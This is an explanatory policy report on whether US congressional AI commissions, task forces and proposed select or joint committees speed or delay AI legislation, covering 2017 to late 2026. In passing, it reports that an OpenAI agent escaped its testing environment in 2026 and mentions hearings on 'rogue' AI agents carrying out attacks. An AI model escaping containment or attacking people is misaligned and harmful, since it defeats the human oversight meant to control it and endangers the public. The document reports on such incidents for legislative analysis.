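The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created in the defence law for fiscal 2022, is the closest recent parallel to NSCAI. Eric Schmidt, who chaired NSCAI, is a commissioner. Senator Todd Young, one of the four hosts of the Senate's AI forums, chairs the commission, and other sitting members of Congress also serve on it.

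Like NSCAI, the commission made proposals before its final report. It issued proposals for the Pentagon in May 2024, and Congress put provisions based on them into that year's defence law, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024). The commission's final report, published in April 2025, made 49 recommendations, by the count in the Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025). The law firm Goodwin (2025) traced the military biotechnology provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence law, which include a Biotechnology Management Office in the Pentagon, to that report.

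By 1 January 2026, 21 provisions reflecting the commission's advice had become law, according to NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026). NSCEB (2026) reported that the total had reached 26 by August. The commission counts provisions, includes partial matches, and may count several provisions for one recommendation, so the total does not mean that 26 of its 49 recommendations became law. For example, the table on the cyber commission in the National Security Archive's *Cyberspace Solarium Recommendations in FY21 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020) matches seven sections of the law to a single recommendation, on the federal cyber workforce.

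The commission's influence is also hard to separate from that of others. The fiscal 2026 law included the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies. The commission had supported that bill, but the House passed a version in September 2024, seven months before the commission's final report.

The commission's largest requests have done less well. It asked for at least $15 billion over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2026 defence bill included five increases of $5 million each and $157 million for a naval laboratory, according to NSCEB's *SASC Recognizes Importance of Biotechnology in Shaping Conventional Warfare* (2025). A central recommendation, a national office to coordinate biotechnology policy,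 was still a proposal in August 2026, when supporters had submitted it as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence bill.

Congress let this commission keep working after its report. By August 2026 its members and staff had visited 24 states and were publishing draft bills on their website. NSCAI, by contrast, closed seven months after its final report.

### A list that Congress could not change

The base closure commissions had far more influence than any of these because of the procedure Congress gave them. In the 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005 rounds, the Defense Secretary proposed a list of closures, the commission could add or remove bases, and the President then had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within about 45 days. The President could veto that resolution, so opponents would in practice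 have needed two-thirds of each chamber. The first round, in 1988, used a slightly different procedure.

Congress never blocked a list of base closures. Brookings' *When and why does Congress create fiscal commissions?* puts the savings at about $12 billion a year. Members could speak and vote against closing the base in their own district, knowing that it would probably close anyway. Most commissions' advice lapses if Congress does nothing, but Congress had arranged for these closures to go ahead unless it blocked them.

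This method suits problems where members agree on the goal and disagree only about who should bear the losses. On AI, members of Congress disagree about the goal itself, including whether the federal government should place duties on developers at all, so they would probably not let a commission write rules that take effect automatically. Congress was reluctant to give up control even over military bases, and turned down several Pentagon requests for another round of closures after the one in 2005.

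### Simpson-Bowles and other failures

In January 2010 the Senate voted on a bill to create a commission on the federal debt whose plan would have received a guaranteed vote. The bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed, and several senators who had cosponsored it voted against it. President Obama then set up a commission by executive order, led by Republican Alan Simpson and Democrat Erskine Bowles, but he could not require Congress to vote on its plan.

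Twelve of the commission's 18 members were sitting members of Congress. Its plan had to cover taxes, health care, Social Security and other spending, and needed approval from 14 members before it could go to Congress. Only 11 approved it in December 2010. Paul Ryan, who would soon chair the House Budget Committee, voted against it, and Obama gave it little support. Brookings notes that Congress later enacted parts of the plan.

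Congress tried again in 2011 with a joint committee of 12 lawmakers, half from each party, who had to find $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years or trigger $1.2 trillion in automatic cuts. They still could not agree, because Democrats insisted on tax increases in return for cuts to the large benefit programmes and Republicans refused. The automatic cuts took effect.

Partisan appointments and bad timing hurt the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009. Democratic leaders chose six members and Republican leaders chose four. The commission approved its report in 2011 by a vote of six to four along party lines. Congress had already passed its main financial reform law by then, and it had not asked the commission for recommendations. The Economy of the Future Commission Act could produce the same six-to-four split.

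Congress created a commission on government secrecy in 1994. According to Just Security, the commission's report won wide praise in the media but made no headway in Congress and drew little response from the White House.

### Advice about Congress itself

Even the more successful commissions had little success when they told Congress to reorganise itself. The 9/11 Commission wanted either a joint committee on intelligence, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had power over bills, or one committee in each chamber that controlled policy and money. Congress adopted neither. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed a select committee on cybersecurity in each chamber and the revival of the Office of Technology Assessment. According to Ma, Congress has shown "no appetite" for putting cybersecurity under one committee, and it has not revived the office.

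The biotechnology commission (NSCEB) has drafted a bill for a new congressional science and technology adviser, which its *Legislative Drafts* lists among proposals that no member had yet introduced. Committee chairs lose nothing when Congress creates an office in the Pentagon, but a new committee would take subjects away from them. A commission that proposes an AI committee will probably face resistance from chairs for that reason.

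### What researchers have found

In *Discharging Congress* (2002), the political scientist Colton Campbell used interviews and case studies to examine why Congress hands work to commissions. He found that legislators wanted expertise, a lighter workload and protection from blame, often at the same time. The study explains why Congress creates commissions better than it explains what happens to their advice. Politicians may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they wanted to avoid blame.

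Jordan Tama tested influence more directly in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011). He built a dataset of national security commissions since the early 1980s, judged how far each had led to reform, and added interviews and case studies. Commissions had more influence if they were formed after a crisis or had narrow mandates. Those set up by the executive branch generally had more influence than those set up by Congress. This last finding counts against the AI proposals, although the later cyber commission shows that a congressional commission can be influential. Tama's evidence also comes only from national security, where the parties cooperate more than they do on regulating companies.

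Amy Zegart's "Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes" (2004) sorted presidential commissions by purpose and questioned the common belief that presidents appoint them mainly to bury a problem. Some build public support for a policy, others give officials new information, and others bring rival interests together to reach a compromise. Counting new laws is therefore the wrong test for many of them. But Zegart did not classify commissions by how well they worked, and presidents may have different motives from Congress.

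In later work on intelligence reform, Zegart examined 12 reports on the intelligence agencies and counterterrorism from the decade before September 2001. The reports made 340 recommendations for improving the intelligence agencies, and the government fully carried out 35, or about 10%.

### Which conditions matter most

The table sets five cases against the conditions that might explain their results.

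| | 9/11 Commission | Cyberspace Solarium | Biotechnology | Base closures | Simpson-Bowles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Terrorist attacks | None | None | None | Rising debt, but no immediate deadline |
| Mandate | Broad | Broad | Broad | Very narrow | Very broad |
| Sitting members of Congress | None | Yes, including both co-chairs | Yes, including the chair | None | 12 of 18 |
| Draft bill text | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No |
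| Route into law | Separate bills | Annual defence law | Annual defence law | The law creating the process | None |
| Forced decision | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Campaign after the report | Private successor | Private successor | The commission itself | Not needed | Private campaign |
| Result | Two major laws | 29 of 82 recommendations in place in October 2025 | 26 provisions in law by August 2026 | Every list took effect | Plan fell three votes short |

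No single condition was present in every success. A crisis can make up for a lack of bill text or sitting members of Congress, as it did for the 9/11 Commission. Without a crisis, the cyber and biotechnology commissions needed several practical advantages, and they made most progress on measures that could go into the defence law. Sitting members helped because they served on the right committees and could offer the amendments themselves, but the 12 on the Simpson-Bowles commission brought their parties' disagreements with them.

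Agreement among the commissioners seems almost necessary for their advice to become law, but it probably reflects how divided the parties already are as much as how well the commission works. Campaigning afterwards helps, but has little effect on its own. Simpson and Bowles helped found a well-funded group to promote a debt deal, and Congress still did not pass one.

Brookings adds two conditions missing from the table: agreement on a clearly defined problem, and support from the President and congressional leaders. Both were present in 1983, when Congress reformed Social Security on a commission's advice. The programme was months from being unable to pay full benefits, and President Reagan and the Democratic Speaker, Tip O'Neill, both backed the compromise.

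The main weakness in all the evidence is that Congress often creates a commission when it is already close to acting, so the commission may have had little to do with a law that follows. Crises make the problem worse, because the same event prompts both the commission and the law. Famous cases can also make commissions look less effective than they are, because a commission on a subject that nobody could settle, such as the debt, starts with worse odds. A fair test would compare similar problems with and without a commission, but there are too few of them to do that well.

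The closest comparison comes from homeland security. In early 2001 a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of attacks on American soil and proposed a single agency for homeland security. Congress did not take up the idea until after the September 11 attacks, and it created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. The commission could not make Congress act, but it had worked out much of the plan before the attacks.

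## Do these bodies delay legislation?

These bodies probably delay legislation a little, though much less than their critics think. Opponents of regulation sometimes propose a study instead of a vote, and the Senate forums took months that committees could have used to advance bills. But no AI bill with clear majority support seems to have failed because a caucus, commission or task force was still at work. Congress has also left broad AI rules unfinished when it had no major study under way. Disputes over state laws, the Senate's 60-vote rule and opposition from President Trump are bigger reasons that it hasn't finished them.

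### The charge

On 16 September 2026 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would require companies that sell advanced AI in the United States to build in a "kill switch". Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could mean more delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

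The advocacy groups that responded to the Senate roadmap in 2024 had made a similar complaint about Chuck Schumer's year of consultation. Other critics see studies as political cover. Paul's committee would have given senators that cover, since they could have backed the committee without voting for or against a kill switch.

A Congress lasts two years, so a late report leaves no time to pass the bills based on it. The House AI task force reported in the last weeks of its Congress, so its members had to start again in the next one.

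The technology also changes while members study it. Rep. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, worried that AI would outpace lawmakers. In an article that Rep. Dave Min's office republished, Frost said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible safeguards in place, and imagined that ten years later "the house is on fire". The House task force is an example of this problem. Its report had no chapter on catastrophic risk, and 19 months later an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment.

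Together, these complaints amount to the charge that Congress studies a technology in its early years, publishes advice as its term runs out, and starts again two years later when the technology has moved on, while other people write the rules. In March 2024, a month after House leaders created the task force, the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on "White House Overreach on AI". Just Security's *House Meeting on White House AI Overreach Highlights Congressional Inaction* reported that everyone there agreed that Congress had failed to regulate AI and that this had led the executive branch and the states to act. Members of Congress now argue mainly about the rules that states wrote in those years.

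### The replies

Ted Lieu responded to the charge of delay in September 2024, while co-chairing the task force, by saying that members should learn what AI can and cannot do, and its risks and benefits, before voting on it, according to HR Brew's *Comprehensive legislation governing AI technology unlikely this session, lawmaker says* (2024). He added that Congress could influence companies without passing laws, for instance by holding hearings or embarrassing them in the press.

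Paul's objection to the kill switch shows why knowledge matters. He warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that analyses prescriptions. If the bill was that broad, an existing committee could have narrowed the definition at a markup, without a new committee and another report.

The need to learn was also a better argument for waiting in 2017 or 2023 than it is now. Some of the members who had studied AI longest wanted Congress to act. On the day Paul objected, ten House members wrote to their leaders asking for urgent action on AI. Six of them had served on the 2024 task force, including its co-chairs, Lieu and Jay Obernolte.

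Supporters also argue that agreement between the parties takes time, and that members who work on a report together may later write a bill together. There is some evidence for this. Obernolte backed a ten-year ban on most state AI laws in 2025, and a year later he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored a bill to impose binding federal duties on developers. But Trahan had not been on the task force, and the incidents of 2026 could have changed Obernolte's mind even if he had not been on it either.

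The strongest argument against the claim that these bodies delay legislation is that nobody had a majority to pass it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in mid-September 2026 neither party had united behind a plan, and some members doubted that Congress needed to act at all. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans, but that members disagreed widely within both parties.

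Republicans also split on children's safety. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican who had served on the House task force, played down the verdict when a reporter asked how it should affect an AI bill. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called it hugely significant and wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported both reactions.

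Still, the claim that the bills lacked a majority is partly a guess, because party leaders decide which bills get a vote. Schumer never forced votes on the 2024 election bills. Kennedy's bill failed because one senator objected, which doesn't show how the others would have voted.

### How long the bodies took

The table follows the main AI study bodies from their creation to the first bill and the first law that drew on their work. Deciding whether a law drew on a body's work takes judgement. The table includes even small borrowings, so the bodies look more productive than they would under a stricter test.

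| Body | Created | Report | First resulting bill | First resulting law | Months from creation to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House AI Caucus | May 2017 | None | FUTURE of AI Act, December 2017 | Defence law of August 2018, which adopted the bill's definition of AI | 15 |
| House subcommittee inquiry led by Will Hurd and Robin Kelly | February 2018 | September 2018 | None, though the House adopted a resolution in 2020 | None | No law |
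| NSCAI | August 2018 | March 2021, after earlier instalments | Defence bill of 2020 | Defence law of January 2021 | 29 |
| Senate AI Caucus | March 2019 | None | Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, May 2019 | National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | 22 |
| Financial Services task force | May 2019 | None | Improving Digital Identity Act, 2020 | None | No law |
| National AI Research Resource Task Force | January 2021 | January 2023 | CREATE AI Act, July 2023 | None | No law after 71 months |
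| Senate working group and its forums | June 2023 | May 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, October 2023 | Defence law of December 2023 | 6 |
| House AI task force | February 2024 | December 2024 | American Leadership in AI Act, April 2026 | None | No law after 34 months |
| House Democratic commission | December 2025 | Due by the end of 2026 | None | None | No law after 12 months |

Four of the nine bodies influenced a law, each through the annual defence law, and none waited for a final report. The two caucuses never wrote one, NSCAI sent draft text a year before it finished, and the Senate working group's first provisions passed five months before it published its roadmap. How soon each of the four first influenced a law depended more on when a suitable defence bill was available than on how long its study took.

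The House task force is stronger evidence for the critics, but most of the wait came after its study. The task force took ten months to report, and its co-chairs took another 16 months to introduce a bill together. The report may have contributed to the later wait, since it was too vague to turn quickly into legal text.

The research resource task force delivered its plan in the first month of a new Congress, so members had almost two full years to act on it. The CREATE AI Act still expired without a floor vote, and the complaint about the calendar cannot explain that failure.

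The table strongly supports the critics in one respect. In nine and a half years, none of these bodies has led to a law that puts safety duties on AI developers. The four first laws in the table all concern how the government itself defines, studies, buys or tests AI.

### Laws and bills without a study body

If study bodies were the main cause of delay, AI bills that nobody sent to a commission or task force should do better. One that did was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced in June 2024 and Trump signed 11 months later, on 19 May 2025. The Senate passed it without objection in two successive Congresses, and the House approved it by 409 votes to 2. In February 2026, it was the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker*, which covers selected AI bills.

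The Take It Down Act was easier to pass than a general AI law for several reasons. The harm was plain, and victims could describe it. One was a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to make fake nude images of her. Congress could use familiar tools, a criminal offence and a deadline for removing images, without creating a new agency or settling the dispute over state AI laws. The president and first lady wanted the bill. Free speech groups warned that platforms would remove lawful posts to meet the 48-hour deadline, but they persuaded few members.

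In July 2026 Rep. Ted Lieu said he could not name a single law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed that term (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the House under those leaders, so he either overlooked it or did not count the duty it places on platforms as a guardrail on AI.

But another bill on the same subject, which also had no study body in its way, did much worse. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, on lawsuits by deepfake victims, in July 2024. That December, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its House sponsor, said that Republican leaders were committed to moving it, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), but the House let it expire. The Senate passed it again on 13 January 2026, and in February Steptoe still listed it as passed only by the Senate.

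Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have had the same trouble with a much more ambitious bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Developers would have to take part before releasing their most powerful models. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally, and he wanted to make sure it continued.

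The two senators had studied AI since 2023 through public hearings they held in a committee with power over bills. They also had a specific bill with sponsors from both parties. A year after introducing it, they were still asking for a vote.

In February 2026, all 17 bills listed under "Restrictions on Developers" in Steptoe's tracker had the status "Introduced". That category is broad and also covers chip exports and chatbots for children. The bills that had passed one chamber were mostly modest. The House had approved two to help small businesses use AI, one for a yearly assessment of how terrorists might use generative AI, and one for a pilot programme in consumer product safety. None would regulate how companies build AI models.

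Congress has had similar difficulty with other technology laws. In July 2024 the Senate passed a package on children's online safety and privacy 91 to 3, but the House let it expire.

### What the comparison can show

This evidence is not experimental, because nobody can observe the Congress of 2023 and 2024 without its forums and task force. Leaders tend to set up studies on subjects that already divide members, and legislation on those subjects would probably move slowly anyway. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, by contrast, dealt with a harm that almost everyone wanted to punish, so comparing its 11 months with the 34 months since the House task force began mostly compares an easy subject with a hard one.

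The current Congress is the closest example of one without a task force. Since it began in January 2025, neither chamber has had a bipartisan AI task force or a series of AI forums, and Congress has still not passed a broad AI law. This counts against the idea that members would have acted without such bodies. But the White House changed hands at the same time and Republicans gained control of the Senate, so the lack of study bodies is far from the only difference from the previous Congress.

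The record shows that Congress can pass an AI law without a study body, but also that the lack of one does not guarantee a law.

Schumer's forums may have delayed some of the less disputed AI bills. In 2023 he controlled the Senate floor, the release of ChatGPT had made AI a leading public issue, and President Biden would probably have signed a safety bill. But the largest group of AI bills got through committee only at the end of July 2024, after the forums and the roadmap. If committees had approved the less disputed ones the previous winter, such as the bill on research computing or the one to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, sponsors would have had most of a year to find floor time or add them to a larger bill. Some might have passed, but rules for developers probably would not have, given Cruz's opposition and the Republican House.

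### The fight over state laws

The dispute over preemption probably explains more of the deadlock since 2025 than any study does. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, but the Byrd rule limits it to fiscal matters. According to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states’ AI regulations* (2025), Gus Rossi of the Omidyar Network, which funds public interest AI projects, thought the ban would violate that rule. He saw it as an attempt to establish a Republican position for later fights.

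The ban got further than Rossi expected. Cruz rewrote it for the Senate by tying it to federal money for broadband and computing, which got it past the Byrd rule. He then negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that protected state laws on child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice. Blackburn then withdrew her support. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" with her, and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

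The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, but opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of preemption voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. The vote showed that the Senate would not block state laws with nothing to replace them, but left open whether senators would accept preemption in a federal law that set its own rules.

Trump tried another way to limit state AI laws with his executive order of 11 December 2025. The order set up a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge those laws and directed the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered most burdensome. Because an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, it also directed White House staff to draft a federal law that would.

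The White House sent Congress a blueprint in March 2026. By August no general federal framework had got out of committee in either chamber, according to *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (Boudreaux, 2026). Bipartisan drafts ran into the same dispute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a text that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care). The draft would let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

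Each side therefore has a reason to refuse what the other most wants. Many Republicans and companies want a single national rule in return for accepting regulation, while many Democrats will give up state laws only for federal rules at least as strict. A commission could propose a bargain, but both sides would have to prefer it to leaving the matter with the states.

### The Senate, the White House and the lobbyists

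The Senate's rules are a simpler explanation. Republicans held 53 seats in 2026, so even a bill that all of them supported would have needed seven Democratic votes to end debate. But those rules don't explain why no broad AI safety bill had reached the House floor either, since the House can pass a bill with a simple majority.

Trump's opposition has been the most visible obstacle to AI legislation in the past two years. On social media in September, he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China. Congress rarely overrides a veto, so a bill has little chance of becoming law without the president's support.

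Congress passed no broad AI law in 2023 or 2024, although Biden favoured regulation. The divided Congress and the Senate's 60-vote rule explain this better than presidential opposition does.

Rivalry between committees has a smaller effect. Three of the leading safety proposals would each put a different department in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, and Obernolte and Trahan chose Commerce. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, chose Homeland Security for the AI Kill Switch Act. They introduced it on 23 July 2026 after the OpenAI agent's escape, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) on Lieu's website. Each department answers to different committees, so the choice would affect how much influence their chairs have. The sponsors also disagree on the merits. Trahan told an audience in September that she wanted safety oversight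 in Commerce, where the public could see it, rather than inside the national security agencies.

The influence of lobbying is the hardest to measure. Large technology companies spend tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, and in August 2025 investors and executives backed a new political committee, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. The backers included Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had testified at Cruz's hearing in 2016. The large companies lobbied for the moratorium on state laws, but the Senate removed it almost unanimously. By the autumn of 2026 some industry leaders were asking for regulation. Money has probably influenced what bills contain, especially their preemption clauses, more than whether Congress takes them up.

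### The appeals for a vote in September 2026

Early that month a researcher resigning from Anthropic said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI soon gave similar warnings. Congress had little time to respond. ABC News' *Military funding, AI and more* (2026) reported on 14 September that Johnson had cancelled two weeks of votes, leaving the House one week of business before the November election.

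A group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). They accepted disagreement about how to regulate AI but said Congress had to act. On 15 September Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote on their bill. They argued that recent incidents had ended any doubt about the damage AI agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

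Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, noted that crises tend to bring the parties together. Congress passed large laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns in the two years after the Capitol attack and the worst of the pandemic. As part of the response to the AI panic, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding another caucus, the Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses. One of its aims was to start work on a federal framework.

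Trahan and Don Beyer organised the letter that ten House members sent the next day. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives their main argument, that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills and the House could take them up at once. This was a smaller request than a vote on the FRONTIER Act, which had not got out of committee. It also answered the complaint that Congress lacked agreement, since members of both parties had already voted for those bills. Most of the bills were probably narrow, but passing them would have taken only a few hours of floor time.

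Johnson did not keep the House in session. By 18 September, members had gone home early and would not return until after the election (McDaniel 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*).

The Senate stayed two weeks longer but did no better. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites people who saw only one proposal with a chance before 2027, a bill that Klobuchar was writing with Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. On 15 September Thune called it the right approach but doubted that it would make any progress. Cruz was working towards a markup in the Commerce Committee but did not know whether he could get bipartisan agreement. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no solution that would get a vote. Several senators said their party's policy lunch that day had barely touched on AI regulation.

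Kennedy tried his kill switch bill because he thought it was the only one that could pass soon. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he said a broader AI bill was impossible before the election and probably in the weeks after it. Paul's objection stopped the kill switch bill that day, before any study could have delayed it. Paul proposed a committee as an alternative to the bill, and the bill would have failed whether or not Kennedy accepted the committee.

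On 29 September Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass another measure, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills that week, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency. The next day Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents and promised a bill to make companies liable for the agents' attacks. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described this position as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

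Cantwell published principles for regulation on 7 October, after the Senate had left. The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026) reported that she wanted enforceable federal standards, with testing and outside audits of the most advanced systems before their release. When members returned in November, they had until 11 December to renew government funding and until 3 January to pass any AI bill before it would have to be reintroduced. By early December, none of the safety bills members promoted in September had become law.

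## Would a select or joint committee on AI do better?

A committee with power over AI bills would probably do better than another advisory body, but only if the chairs who now handle those bills agreed to share them. It would also face the same 60-vote rule and the same president as every other committee. Between September and early December 2026, five Democratic senators and a think tank proposed new committees on AI. The proposals differ most on whether the committee could write legislation or only recommend it. Congress had created none of these committees by 7 December.

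### Why the debate turned to committees

In September 2026 Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the two Senate leaders to support a select committee on AI that would start work in the next Congress. He was responding to warnings that month from inside Anthropic, which had alarmed Congress (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned, had warned of a rush to build AI that can improve itself. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist who stayed, put the chance that AI destroys humanity in the next decade at more than 10%.

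Republicans controlled both chambers, so Gallego's letter could only be a request. Advisory panels such as the House Democratic commission had suited a party that could not yet pass bills. After the November election, Democrats could choose the chairs and decide how to organise the committees. Three days after the election, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats would bring many bills on AI systems and data centres. They now had to decide which committees would handle those bills.

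This question came up publicly in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer on 12 November, and a week later he was making AI regulation a main part of his campaign (Popli 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates asking for a plan they could begin on their first day. Van Hollen's plan, in a letter dated 22 November, included a joint committee.

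Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had spent months working on an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs and other Democrats, and that the new majority would produce comprehensive legislation. This plan relied on existing committees.

*The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) reports that Schumer won on 1 December by 38 votes to 12. The ballot was private, and the result is weak evidence of what senators think of a joint committee. Peter Welch of Vermont described his vote for Van Hollen as a vote for change, and Ed Markey of Massachusetts stressed that the party needed a choice. *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (Jalonick and Cappelletti, 2026) also traces the challenge to calls for change after the election. But Van Hollen was a sponsor of the joint committee, and as majority leader he could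 have put it on the Senate's agenda himself.

### What each proposal would create

Senator Ruben Gallego's proposal is the most detailed of those in the Senate. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, describes his request for a committee with members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and hearings on national security. The committee would also study jobs, children's safety, privacy, civil rights, elections and AI's energy use.

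It could therefore compel AI companies to testify, which Schumer's closed forums could not do. But it would produce recommendations for legislation, which other committees would presumably have to turn into bills. It would be something like a commission of sitting senators, but with better access to evidence.

Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, also wanted a bipartisan select committee in the Senate. He thought Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

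Hickenlooper more tentatively asked the leaders to consider a select committee that would complement the existing committees and have the "power and resources" to keep up with the technology. He did not say whether it could handle bills. He said it would keep constant attention on AI and help Democrats become the party that Americans trust on the subject. The second aim makes sense in a letter to party leaders, but Republicans would have little reason to join a committee with that purpose.

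Van Hollen's joint committee was the second part of a three-part plan. First, the Senate would advance existing bipartisan bills, including some on electricity costs, scams, export controls and independent evaluation of the leading AI companies. The joint committee would consult a range of experts and develop longer-term bipartisan legislation, and the existing committees would oversee the industry. Van Hollen also wanted to ban recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) where it could let AI agents escape human control, and to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment.

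This order of work partly answers the objection that a committee would cause delay, because the first bills would not wait for the committee. But Congress would still have to pass them. Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026) pointed out that the letter had no bill text, cost estimate or penalty, though Van Hollen did want developers to be liable for risks from models they had not yet released.

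The Center for American Progress, where Zoë Baird proposed her commission on AI risk, has also argued for a joint select committee, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. The think tank is mainly concerned with automated AI research and development, in which AI systems take over building their successors, and considers the danger urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. Hickenlooper also wants Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement, so action on this narrow subject already has some support in the Senate.

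Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who had backed Van Hollen for leader, went furthest. On 6 December she called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. She also proposed a joint committee on AI safety modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946 (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). The next day Slotkin (2026) wrote that the committee should have "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry. No committee can pass a law, since both chambers must vote. She presumably means that it should have the atomic energy committee's power to receive every bill on its subject and send it to both floors.

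### The objections

Ted Cruz, whose party will lose the Commerce Committee's chair in January, has defended the existing committees. He has an obvious interest in doing so, but the record partly supports him. Committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026. Those bills needed floor time, which party leaders control, rather than a new committee.

His argument is weaker for the broadest bills. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and neither had marked it up by September. Cruz was still trying to arrange a markup of a bipartisan safety bill in the Senate. Existing committees have been better at approving narrow bills than at settling the main dispute, over what duties developers should have and whether federal law should replace state law.

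Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked for specifics. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats as debating how to establish guardrails quickly, and a vague proposal does not help them decide. A useful proposal would have to specify at least which bills the committee would receive, whether other committees could also review them, how many members each party would have, and when the committee would end.

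Some incoming chairs are concerned about their own bills. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, published her principles for AI regulation in October. Martin Heinrich, one of the hosts of the Senate forums, is the senior Democrat on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) notes that this committee oversees the Energy Department's national laboratories and introduced a bill on AI in the department. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the same department to test advanced models. A new committee with power over AI safety could take that subject from Heinrich just as he gained control of it.

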